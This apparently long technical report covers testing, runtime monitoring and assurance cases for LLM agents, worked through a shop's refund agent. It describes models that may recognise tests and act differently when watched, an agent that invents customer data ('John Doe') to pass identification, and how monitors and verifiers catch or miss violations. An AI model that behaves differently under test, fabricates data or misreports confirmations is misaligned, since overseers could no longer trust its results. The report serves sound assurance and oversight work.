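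Running one email 30,000 times gives a bound for that email only. To make a claim about next month's emails, the tester needs a sample of different emails that resemble the ones expected next month. Even at temperature zero, only about 90% of the two Qwen models' recorded failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them.

A covering array can reduce how many times each test must be repeated, because tests share settings. Running each of the 24 configurations on 100 emails gives each value of each setting an average of 600 runs. That is enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points between two values when the success rate is around 90%.

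Finding the cause of a failure is harder because several settings change between any two tests. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) describes an experiment with the model GPT-6 Luna that varied four features of a task and tested 8 of the 16 possible combinations. With those 8, some interactions between two features could not be distinguished from others. The agent attempted each combination twice and succeeded in 8 of the 16 runs, and the paper warns against drawing conclusions from so few runs. A tester who finds a failing configuration should therefore change its settings back one at a time, repeating the test enough times after each change, to find out which settings matter.

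### How large are the effects of settings?

Larger effects take fewer runs to detect. For example, gpt-oss-120b lost 13 points on Azure because the reasoning effort was set wrong, a drop large enough to show up quickly. Rounding and wrong sampling settings have also shifted benchmark scores noticeably.

Liu cites several studies in which changing a prompt's format, paraphrasing it or moving information within it changed how models responded. One study tested 60 combinations of system messages and found that the best choice depended on the size of the model, so a prompt that works well with one model needs to be tested again with another. In another study, a statistical model of the effects of single prompt components and pairs of components explained 72–77% of the variance on arithmetic tasks and left about a quarter unexplained.

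The scaffold can determine whether an agent finishes its task. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) compares scaffolds on writing software tests, with the same model and a limit of 200 model calls. Aider delivered no test in 53.4% of attempts and OpenHands in 59.0%, while Codex CLI and Claude Code delivered one with about 100 calls. In the failed attempts, the model under Aider mostly repeated itself until its reply reached the output limit, and OpenHands mostly spent its calls exploring the project and never wrote a test file.

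More components do not necessarily help. In Liu's experiment with the small Llama model, the agent with only tools scored 0.233 over ten seeds, and the agent with all five components scored 0.177. On school mathematics problems, an agent with three components did best. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, all the tested configurations scored within 0.25 percentage points of one another. Effects measured on a small model may therefore be much larger than those on the model an operator uses.

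Counts of failures can exaggerate differences between scaffolds. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which searches for agent failures, records 143 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the scaffold Terminus 2 and 37 for the same model in Claude Code. But the search covered different tasks and went to different depths in the two scaffolds, so these counts are not failure rates and are not evidence that one scaffold is four times as reliable.

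### Choosing tests by risk

A tester can start with the combinations most likely to fail. Wan and Wang ranked their 400 combinations of disturbances by how often other models had failed on them. With the first 25 tests from this ranking, they found about 80% of the affected Qwen questions, on images not used to make the ranking. The shop could similarly use the old model's failures to decide what to test first on a new one. This works only to the extent that the two models share weaknesses, so it is worth also testing some combinations chosen at random.

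Risk depends on how much harm a failure would do as well as how likely it is. A setting that affects payments therefore deserves more test runs than one that affects the tone of a reply, even if it rarely causes trouble. The architecture can also reduce the testing that some requirements need. If an analyst has proved that the limit check stops unapproved payments whatever the model writes, the approval requirement doesn't need to be tested with different temperatures or prompts. It still needs tests of the settings the proof depends on, such as the payment service's address and the number of retries.

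The shop can also shrink the space by allowing fewer combinations. If it approves five complete configurations and has its software reject all others, it can test each one thousands of times.

A prompt also has a configuration space, because each line can be present or absent. A 40-line prompt has 2⁴⁰ possible versions, more than a trillion. Removing one line at a time requires testing only 41 versions, including the original. Anthropic used this method when it traced part of Claude Code's decline to the length limits in its prompt.

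The method can overlook a line that matters. If the instruction to check the order date appears in two lines, removing either one may change nothing, and a tester might conclude that both are unnecessary. Anyone who plans to delete several lines should therefore test the shortened prompt as a whole. The opposite error is also likely, because with 40 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, about two lines will appear to matter by chance even if none does. A surprising result therefore needs a second test on new tasks.

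### Staged release as a test in use

In a staged release, an operator first sends a small share of real traffic to the new configuration and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. The test uses real customer emails, so its inputs are as varied as those in normal use, and it includes the live router, database and payment service.

Suppose the shop receives 2,000 refund requests a week and sends 5% of them to the new version. After three weeks, the new version has handled 300 requests. If all its decisions were correct, its error rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 15 weeks even if the new version handled every request, and by then the shop or its host will probably have changed something else.

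The shop should keep the old version running for comparison and assign customers to the two versions at random. Otherwise, if a bad batch of lamps led to more complaints, the shop might blame the new version.

This kind of test finds only the errors that someone notices. Anthropic's small trial releases, for example, did not reveal its faults in 2025. A customer will probably complain if the agent refuses a justified claim, but not if it grants an undeserved refund. Staff therefore need to review a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody questioned.

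Failures can also harm real customers. The shop can reduce that harm by starting with a shadow run, in which the new version receives copies of real emails and drafts decisions while the old version continues to act. The new version pays no refunds at this stage, but the shop can't see how customers would have answered its replies. In the next stage, staff could review every refund that the new version proposes before it is paid, including those below 200 euros.

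### When the model can recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. A language model's output depends on everything in its input, and test inputs often differ from real ones. The refund agent's test orders might all have the same date, or the payment service's address might contain the word "test". Such signs may lead the model to behave more or less carefully than it would with real customers.

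Let a be the share of test runs that the model treats as tests, f₁ its failure rate in those runs, and f₂ its failure rate when it treats the situation as real. The tester measures

a · f₁ + (1 − a) · f₂,

but if the model treats all live traffic as real, the rate in use is f₂. Suppose that a is 99% and the tester sees no failures in 30,000 runs. Only about 300 of those runs provide direct evidence about f₂, so the bound on it is 1%, not one in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the runs give no bound at all without some further reason to think that f₁ and f₂ are similar. More runs of the same kind would not help.

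The tester usually doesn't know a, and can't reliably estimate it from the model's written reasoning. In Anthropic's replays of a security incident, stronger hints that the network was real changed what Claude Mythos 5 wrote about its target far more than they changed its actions. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test would therefore not make the remaining runs representative.

It is better to remove the differences that the model could detect. The shop can replay recorded emails with their original dates and order histories. It can also give the simulated payment service the same interface and address as the real one, provided that the sandbox reliably keeps requests from reaching the real service. It can then compare the agent's decisions in the test with those it makes on the same emails in a shadow run. A clear difference would show that the test doesn't represent real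 use. Agreement on a few thousand ordinary refunds is reassuring about such refunds, but it is little evidence about a rare situation that occurs in neither sample.

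## What do checks on the running system add, and what do they cost?

A runtime monitor helps when a situation comes up in use that never came up in testing, because it checks the actual run. It also adds some delay, raises some false alarms and keeps the agent from finishing some tasks.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

Runtime verification means checking a system's trace against a specification while the system is running. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines a monitor as a function that reads a finite trace and returns one of three verdicts. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace meets the specification, "violated" if every continuation breaks it, and "undecided" otherwise.

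Suppose a customer complains and wants 300 euros back, and the refund agent proposes the payment without asking staff.

| Event | "No large refund before approval" | "Every complaint is eventually answered" |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint arrives | Undecided | Undecided |
| Agent looks up the order | Undecided | Undecided |
| Agent proposes a 300-euro refund | Violated | Undecided |

Nothing that happens later can correct a payment made without prior approval, so the monitor can give a verdict immediately. It checks the proposed refund as if it were the next event, finds a violation and blocks the call before any money leaves. The automaton from the workflow proof can also serve as the monitor, following only the path the agent takes instead of searching all of them. Monitoring is most useful for agents without a fixed workflow, where a proof from the graph alone rules nothing out.

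A monitor can never reach a final verdict on the requirement about complaints. However long a complaint has waited, the agent could still answer it later, so no finite trace violates the requirement. No finite trace satisfies it for good either, since another complaint may arrive. Some monitors split "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", as *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes. The verdict would be "presumably false" while a complaint is waiting, so staff could at least see that something is outstanding.

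A deadline lets the monitor detect a missing reply. If the shop requires an answer within 48 hours, the monitor starts a countdown when the complaint arrives and reports a violation if no answer has been sent by the end. It can't prevent the failure, because blocking actions doesn't produce a reply.

Many requirements mix the two types. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives a new proof of the classic result that every property of this kind combines a safety property with a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. For example, a requirement might be that "the agent answers every complaint, and never before looking up the order". A monitor can stop the agent from answering before the lookup, but enforcing that it answers every complaint takes a deadline or a check at the end of the run.

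### A trusted fallback

Engineers supervised controllers they did not trust long before language agents existed. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. An advanced controller without guarantees normally runs the system, a simple safe controller stands by, and a monitor switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing new and complex controllers safely on critical systems.

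The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent harm. If R is the set of states from which the safe controller can keep the system safe, the advanced controller may take an action only if the next state is also in R.

An aircraft needs a real controller as its fallback because it can't stop in the air. The refund agent usually can stop, so its trusted part can be a small piece of ordinary code that withholds the payment, puts the case in the staff queue and sends the customer a fixed message. This code can't judge complaints, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller does not have to match the advanced one's abilities. Systems with more technical tasks can have a more capable fallback. In GURU, which is designed for mission-critical engineering and operations, the trusted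 part is a validated algorithm such as a solver, and a rules engine switches between it and the learned agents.

The timing of checks on agents also differs from classical control. Runtime shields usually guard continuous or reactive controllers, while a gate for an agent has to decide on discrete changes, as *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) explains for cloud infrastructure. A payment, for example, either goes out or doesn't, so the gate can't correct it a moment later the way a controller can correct a car's steering.

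The pattern is attractive because an operator can replace the model without redoing the safety argument, which rests on the monitor and the fallback. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a widely used way of certifying such systems makes the safety argument depend on the model. The refund agent's limit check is independent of the model, but a monitor trained on one model's behaviour is not.

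### Rules and contracts for tool calls

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing runtime rules, each with a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action. For the refund agent, a call to the refund tool could trigger a rule that requests staff approval if the new total is above 200 euros. The language has been applied to programming agents, household agents and self-driving cars. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by programming agents and all hazardous actions by household agents. Each rule took milliseconds to evaluate.

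*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that expresses requirements on the whole sequence of tool calls as assume-guarantee contracts in temporal logic. Each contract has one of three values at every point in a run.

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Idle | The assumption about the agent's surroundings has failed for good |
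| Fail | The agent has broken its guarantee for good, and the assumption has not failed for good |
| Active | Neither has happened so far |

One of the paper's contracts requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, the contract's value changes to "fail" before the refund runs. A contract that requires a reply stays "active" while the customer waits and changes to "fail" if the run ends without a reply, so "active" doesn't mean that the agent has done everything it should.

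Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The procedures permit some of the benchmark's tasks and forbid others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
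| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The gap grew with the number of rules. On tasks with ten or more rules, the agent completed 18% of permitted tasks when the procedure was in its prompt, 6% with the judge and 100% with ContrAgent. When the researchers switched to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker agent completed only 68% of permitted tasks under ContrAgent, because a monitor can't make a model more capable.

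The benchmark suits this method well because it supplies each procedure as a graph of constraints, which the researchers could compile into contracts. An organisation whose policy is written in prose must first translate it into logic. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software. In a separate replay of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, the contracts caught only about 75%. Nearly all the misses happened because no contract covered the violation, and very few because the monitor misread an event.

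In a replay of recorded prompt-injection attacks, ContrAgent would have reduced the success rate against GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%, but its rules used the benchmark's own reference solutions to identify legitimate recipients. Across all the models in the replay, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only changed what the agent wrote in its reply.

### Warning before a violation

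A rule may fire too late if the danger builds gradually. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot is allowed to turn on the stove and to fetch a parcel, but if it does both, the danger grows with every minute it is away.

ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

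P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times the recordings show this move, nᵢ is the number of all moves out of state i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow it. The added 1 prevents a possible move from getting probability zero just because it hasn't happened yet. If the robot left a state 20 times without ever going straight to the unsafe one, and three next states are possible, the estimate for the unsafe one is 1/23, or about 4.3%.

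During a run, the monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onward. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes. If θ were 0.9, it would intervene at a probability of 0.86.

In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios. The driving software was not a language agent, but the monitor works the same way for both. With the threshold θ set to 0.3, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, three of them less than a second ahead. The monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives from six scenarios, but if each scenario counts as one independent test, this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%. A threshold of 0.7 produced the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but the monitor then also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so that warning is not evidence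 that it can detect danger so early.

The monitor learned each chain from only 30 runs. For the household tasks, Wang, Wei and colleagues calculate that it would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the chosen facts include everything relevant about the past. An operator who replaces the model also has to record new runs, because the chain describes the old model's behaviour.

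### How much safer do monitors make agents?

Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing safety in language agents. In one study they review, monitoring cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. In another, a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

The first figure comes from ProbGuard's tests with a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o mini. The researchers tried responding to a warning either by ending the run or by adding the warning to the prompt so that the model could reconsider.

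| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| End the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| End the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| End the run | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

The share of unsafe runs fell from 40.63% to 14.07%, a relative reduction of 65.37%. The agent was still unsafe in about one run in seven, and at least 38% of runs ended with neither harm nor a finished task. The review gives the completion rate as 80.4%, but the rate was 47.74%, which is 80.4% of the original 59.38%.

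The 94% figure comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, who tested customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer on the benchmark τ-bench. The agents ran on GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, two small open models. Before each action, the same model checked its own proposal under a separate prompt. The researchers measured the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule at any point:

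SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ).

Here Rᵢ is 1 if task i ends with the right result and 0 otherwise, and Vᵢ is 1 if the run contains at least one violation. The table compares agents that had no verifier with agents whose verifier also had the policy in its prompt.

| Model and tasks | Success without verifier | Safe success without verifier | Success with verifier | Safe success with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
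| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was therefore already close to zero without a verifier, and the verifier did not lower it in any of the four cases. The review nevertheless lists "Enforcement reduces SSR" as one of the field's main claims. Sah and colleagues' "verifier tax" is mainly the extra model calls, which multiplied the number of tokens by two to nearly three.

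The 94.1% applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. This model used invented customer or order data in 93.7% of its retail runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer did not want to give any personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test environment accepted this as identification. The verifier's instructions, which the paper prints in full, would have required it to approve the same search, because searching is how an agent finds out who a customer is. This is probably much of the reason why the verifier blocked many actions but hardly any runs were safe. Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result.

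A high share of blocked actions can be misleading even without such a gap. If an agent proposes ten forbidden actions in one run and the monitor has an independent 94% chance of catching each, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. Repeated attempts at the same forbidden action also raise the count of blocked actions. A monitor that blocked every action would score 100% but would also stop the agent from serving the shop's customers.

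Safe success also has a weakness, because the score depends on which rules are counted. Xiao and colleagues scored recorded runs of Claude 3.7 on a newer version of the benchmark, counting a task as a success only if the agent completed it in all four attempts without breaking a rule. The score was 0% in all three fields, but almost every successful run had broken a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the scores were 59%, 26% and 19%. Operators should therefore report violations of each rule separately, so that readers can distinguish a badly timed message from a wrong payment.

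Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence from ProbGuard and from Sah and colleagues as Very Low certainty, meaning the true figures are likely to differ substantially from the reported ones. Seven of the nine main claims in their review get this rating, usually because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow field. Sah and colleagues say that much larger models may recover differently after a block, and the models in both studies are far behind the best ones of late 2026.

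### Delay and false alarms

A check in ordinary code adds very little delay. In the prompt-injection replay, ContrAgent needed 0.16 milliseconds per call. ProbGuard took about 430 milliseconds per decision for the household agent, but less than 50 when it calculated the probabilities for all states in advance. In the driving tests it took about 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Asking a language model takes longer still, and Ferrando (2025) warns in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that it may take too long for driving or medical robotics. An online shop can easily wait a second before it pays a refund, but it should read the refund total after the slow check.

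False alarms are a bigger problem for the shop. ContrAgent wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of recorded safe runs for 19 of 23 models, and 4.5% for the worst. If the shop handles 2,000 requests a week and two involve a real violation, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 needless blocks. Even if the monitor caught both violations, about ten out of eleven alarms would be false. Staff may then start approving blocked actions without reading them.

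### Language models as monitors

Ordinary code cannot check some requirements, such as a rule against misleading customers, but a language model can at least attempt to judge them. The R-Judge benchmark tests whether an evaluator can find the unsafe runs among 571 recorded agent runs. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, ContrAgent, which uses rules about tool calls, scored 91.8% and GPT-4o scored 74.4%. But AgentAuditor, which uses a Gemini 2 model with a memory of earlier cases, did better than ContrAgent. The runs that ContrAgent missed were unsafe because of what they meant, which its rules could not express.

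On SOPBench, however, the judge model blocked so much that the agent completed only 24% of permitted tasks. A judge may also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same model.

It therefore makes sense to run ordinary code first and ask a model only about what remains. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tested this arrangement with an 8-billion-parameter model on questions that required several searches. Fixed checks in code produced eight of the nine corrections, and the model judge produced the other. Without these checks, the agent answered none of ten questions and kept going until it hit a limit. In the best configuration with them, it answered eight and declined the other two. The study covered only 47 runs on five different questions. Some of the improvement may also have come from changes to the agent's loop, such as a limit on how much of each search result it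 read.

### After a block

Ending the run is the simplest response, but it is not always safe. If a monitor shuts down the household robot while the stove is on, the fire risk remains, so the fallback has to turn off the stove first. Similarly, if the refund agent has already promised a customer 300 euros and the monitor then blocks the payment, someone has to correct the promise.

The monitor can also return the reason for the block and let the agent try again. ContrAgent can send the agent a message that it must check the policy before issuing a refund, redirect the call to a safer alternative, or pass the case to a person. But in the healthcare tasks on SOPBench, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't retry after a block, even though it was allowed to.

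More retries may not help either. In the tests by Sah and colleagues, fewer than 5% of rejections were followed by another in the same turn. In 28 runs the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, each time for the same reason, and only one of those runs succeeded. The researchers had the system carry out the last proposal after the third rejection so that the experiment could continue, but operators should not do this for payments.

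A better approach is to help the agent find a permitted action. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which checks rules as the model writes a tool call and steers the model towards a compliant call. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

If the agent finds no permitted action, the run must still end. Afoud and Wu allow each check a fixed number of rejections, after which the agent stops and reports which check blocked it. The refund agent could get one retry after a block. If the retry also fails, ordinary code would put the case in the staff queue with the customer's email, the order record and the name of the rule, and tell the customer that a person will reply.

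## What do standards ask for, and when does the evidence expire?

Standards for dangerous systems often ask for an assurance case, which sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that assurance should make it rational to believe that harmful failures will be rare, with "rare" stated as a number, such as at most one failure in a million demands. The evidence covers only one configuration, so if the shop changes its refund agent, even strong evidence may no longer apply to the version it runs.

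### One branch for the refund agent

The shop might claim, "In configuration 17, no payment brings the total refunds on an order to more than 200 euros unless staff approved that payment beforehand." Configuration 17 refers to a complete record of versions and settings. An analyst splits the claim into smaller ones until direct evidence can support each one.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the evidence depends on |
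|---|---|---|
| 1. Every payment passes through the limit check | Workflow proof; comparison of payment records with the check's log | Tool list, location of the payment key, network rules |
| 2. The check allows only refunds within the limit or with a matching approval | Solver result for the permission rules; code review | Text of the rules, value of the limit |
| 3. The total is up to date, and the payment service pays each request exactly and only once | Model checking of simultaneous refunds; test with a lost confirmation | Database, retries, version of the payment service |
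| 4. Only staff can create approvals | Review of access rights; attempts to forge an approval | List of approvers, login system |
| 5. The running system is configuration 17 | Attestation; settings read from the live system | Everything above |

The argument is that an unapproved payment above the limit could go through only if it bypassed the check, the rule or the total was wrong, or an approval was false. The first four claims rule these out, and the fifth connects those claims to the system in use. If the analyst has 1% doubt about each of the five claims, the doubt about the main claim could be as high as 5%.

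None of this depends on the model's behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby place designs on a spectrum by how much "credit" the assurance case takes for the AI component, and this branch takes none. The main evidence in the branch for correct decisions, by contrast, is a count of the model's right and wrong decisions on a sample of emails.

A reviewer should also look for defeaters, which are reasons why the main claim might be false even though the evidence is genuine. Without this search, the people writing the case may collect only evidence in its favour. A staff web page that pays refunds directly would be a defeater for the first claim. The shop would then have to close that route or send it through the check, and record what it did.

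### Published standards, drafts and guidance

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, as when a sensor stops a press because a hand is in the way. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, safety functions without AI that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. The refund agent can't injure anyone, but its limit check follows the second pattern. TR 5469 also classes AI techniques by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards in full, can apply them with extra measures, or know of no adequate method. A large language model would probably fall in the last class, which is a good reason to put a guard around it.

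A successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC includes architectures in the specification's scope, along with the ways security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* dates the examples project from May 2024. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for the requirements part, gives February 2025 as the start of work.

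The 42119 series covers testing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) adapts an existing series of software testing standards to AI. Under it, testers choose their methods according to the risks of the system and its components. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* is closer to the methods described so far. It includes formal methods and simulation, and covers the interaction between AI components and ordinary ones. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers simulate attacks.

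UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case and leaves the design to the manufacturer. The National Academies cite it as a good example of how to document design decisions, tests and mitigations, with evidence and reasoning behind every claim. In aviation, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for products that contain machine learning. The drafts focus on models that engineers train in advance and then freeze. An agent whose host can replace the model at any time would not fit that process well.

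The US standards institute NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, with security and identity among its main concerns. Compliance with the results will be voluntary. Casper and Mindermann coordinated a companion report on agents that sets out ten principles, also voluntary. "Validated deployment" applies before release and "runtime assurance" during operation, so the operator still has work to do after a system passes a test. For each principle, the companion report describes rules in several jurisdictions and technical practices from industry. It warns that some of these practices are much more mature than others, and that no single company in the supply chain can ensure an agent's safety alone.

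| Document | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | Information, no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Project, publication unconfirmed | Requirements planned for part 1 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | Requirements for those who adopt it |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Draft, at the approval stage in February 2026 | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Project registered in April 2025 | Guidance |
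| UL 4600 | Published, third edition 2023 | Requirements for those who adopt it |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in 2025, publication unconfirmed | Meant to support certification |
| NIST's initiative on agents | Under way since February 2026 | Voluntary |
| Singapore companion report | Published July 2026 | Voluntary |

Even the published standards in this table bind only those who adopt them, unless a law, a regulator or a contract demands compliance.

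### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people are creditworthy. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if the shop gave it a tool for deciding which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

A high-risk system must have accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity suited to its purpose, and must perform consistently throughout its life. The provider declares the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The provider must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date afterwards. The documentation must explain how the software components build on one another, name the relevant versions, describe changes over the system's life, and include dated and signed test reports. The system must log events automatically.

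The Act calls a change a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and the change either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, so a customer who reconfigures a purchased agent can become responsible for the whole agent.

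A provider therefore has a reason to describe likely changes in advance. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined beforehand and documented. It is less clear how far a provider can plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. A plan that lists the tests a replacement must pass seems easier to defend than one that only provides for regular updates.

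These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts. Most systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Operators of these systems avoid a sudden reassessment, but they have a reason to put off redesigning them.

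### Baselines and the tracing of changes

A configuration baseline is an approved record of every version and setting in a system at a given time. NIST SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must follow, required baselines long before language agents existed. It also requires agencies to analyse how each change would affect security before they make it. An inventory entry such as "payment client, version 4.2" is only part of a baseline, which also records the address the client contacts and whether retries are on.

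To trace a change, the analyst records for each piece of evidence e the set D(e) of components, settings and assumptions on which it depends. If Δ is the set of things that changed, e survives when

D(e) ∩ Δ = ∅.

If the system changes after the analysis, the evidence becomes suspect, and so does every claim that relies on it, up to the main claim. The analyst then repeats the analysis or explains why the change makes no difference.

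The rule can miss expired evidence if the recorded dependencies are incomplete. When Anthropic removed its old workaround for dropped tokens in 2025, its engineers did not know that the workaround was also hiding a second fault. New components are particularly easy to miss. A new tool appears in no D(e), so a program that applies the rule literally would mark all the evidence as still valid. D(e) therefore has to include assumptions about what is absent, such as that only the web shop can edit an order.

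Some changes never appear in the shop's version history. The host may update its serving software, the payment service may change its retry rules, and customers may learn which complaints succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that each week there is a 2% chance of a relevant change that nobody notices. The probability that the evidence still describes the system after t weeks is then 0.98ᵗ, which falls to about one half after 34 weeks. Few operators could estimate their own figure, but a fixed expiry date at least prevents a three-year-old test from counting as current.

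### A new model version and a new tool

Suppose the shop wants to install a new version of the model and add a tool called "update contact details". The tool lets the agent replace the email address on an order, because customers often write from a new one. The refund limit, the permission rules for refunds and the payment service stay the same.

| Evidence for configuration 17 | New model version | New tool |
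|---|---|---|
| Proof that the limit check comes before every payment | Survives | Run again with the new step in the graph |
| Solver result for the refund rules | Survives | Survives; the new tool needs a rule of its own |
| Model checking of simultaneous refunds | Survives | Survives if the tool cannot write to the refund total |
| Review of who can create approvals | Survives | Survives if the tool cannot edit staff accounts |
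| Proof that order details go only to the customer who placed the order | Survives | Fails |
| Measured rate of correct decisions | Redo | Redo |
| Tests of the chat template and parser | Redo | Redo for calls to the new tool |
| Monitor trained on the old agent's runs | Retrain and test | Retrain and test |
| Expected measurement for attestation | Update if it covers the weights | Update if it covers the tool list |

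The proof of confidentiality fails even though nobody changed the reply filter. The filter sends order details only to the address on the order, and the proof assumed that the customer supplied this address at the time of purchase. With the new tool, a stranger can write "I have a new address" and ask for the details of Anna's order a minute later. The filter will send them because the two addresses match. One remedy is to make the address change take effect only after Anna confirms it from the old address. The analyst would then have to prove that ordinary code enforces the confirmation, because the model may wrongly report that Anna has confirmed.

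Redoing the proofs takes little time because the workflow is small and programs do the searching, but testing whether decisions are correct takes longer. About 300 decisions without an error would be enough to support the 99% requirement, but if the new version is right 99.5% of the time, it has only about a 22% chance of passing that test. With about 1,950 decisions and up to 12 errors allowed, its chance of passing would be about 80%. People must also judge the right decision in each case, and their time may cost more than running the model.

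The new tool affects the rate of correct decisions even for customers who never change their address. Rodríguez and colleagues found that tool descriptions alone can alter how often a model refuses harmful requests, so the shop cannot assume that refund decisions will stay the same when it adds a description.

The shop would be sensible to make the two changes separately, with a staged release for each. It would have to test the decisions twice, but if the results got worse, it would know which change to reverse. It should also watch the staff queue, because a new model that writes more persuasive summaries may get more unjustified refunds approved.

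### Updating the case from live measurements

UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the corresponding claim may be false, even if nothing bad has happened yet. These indicators are more useful than a general dashboard because someone has decided beforehand which claim each measurement would undermine.

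For the first claim in the refund agent's case, the indicator could be the number of payments that appear in the payment service's records but have no matching entry from the limit check. The threshold is zero, so a single unmatched payment is reason to suspend the claim and stop automatic refunds. To check that decisions are correct, staff could review 100 randomly chosen decisions a week and raise an alarm if they find four or more errors. This would give a false alarm in about 2% of weeks if the true error rate is exactly 1%, and would raise the alarm in about 74% of weeks if the rate rises to 5%. A rise to 2% would usually go unnoticed for some time, so the shop should also add up the results over several months.

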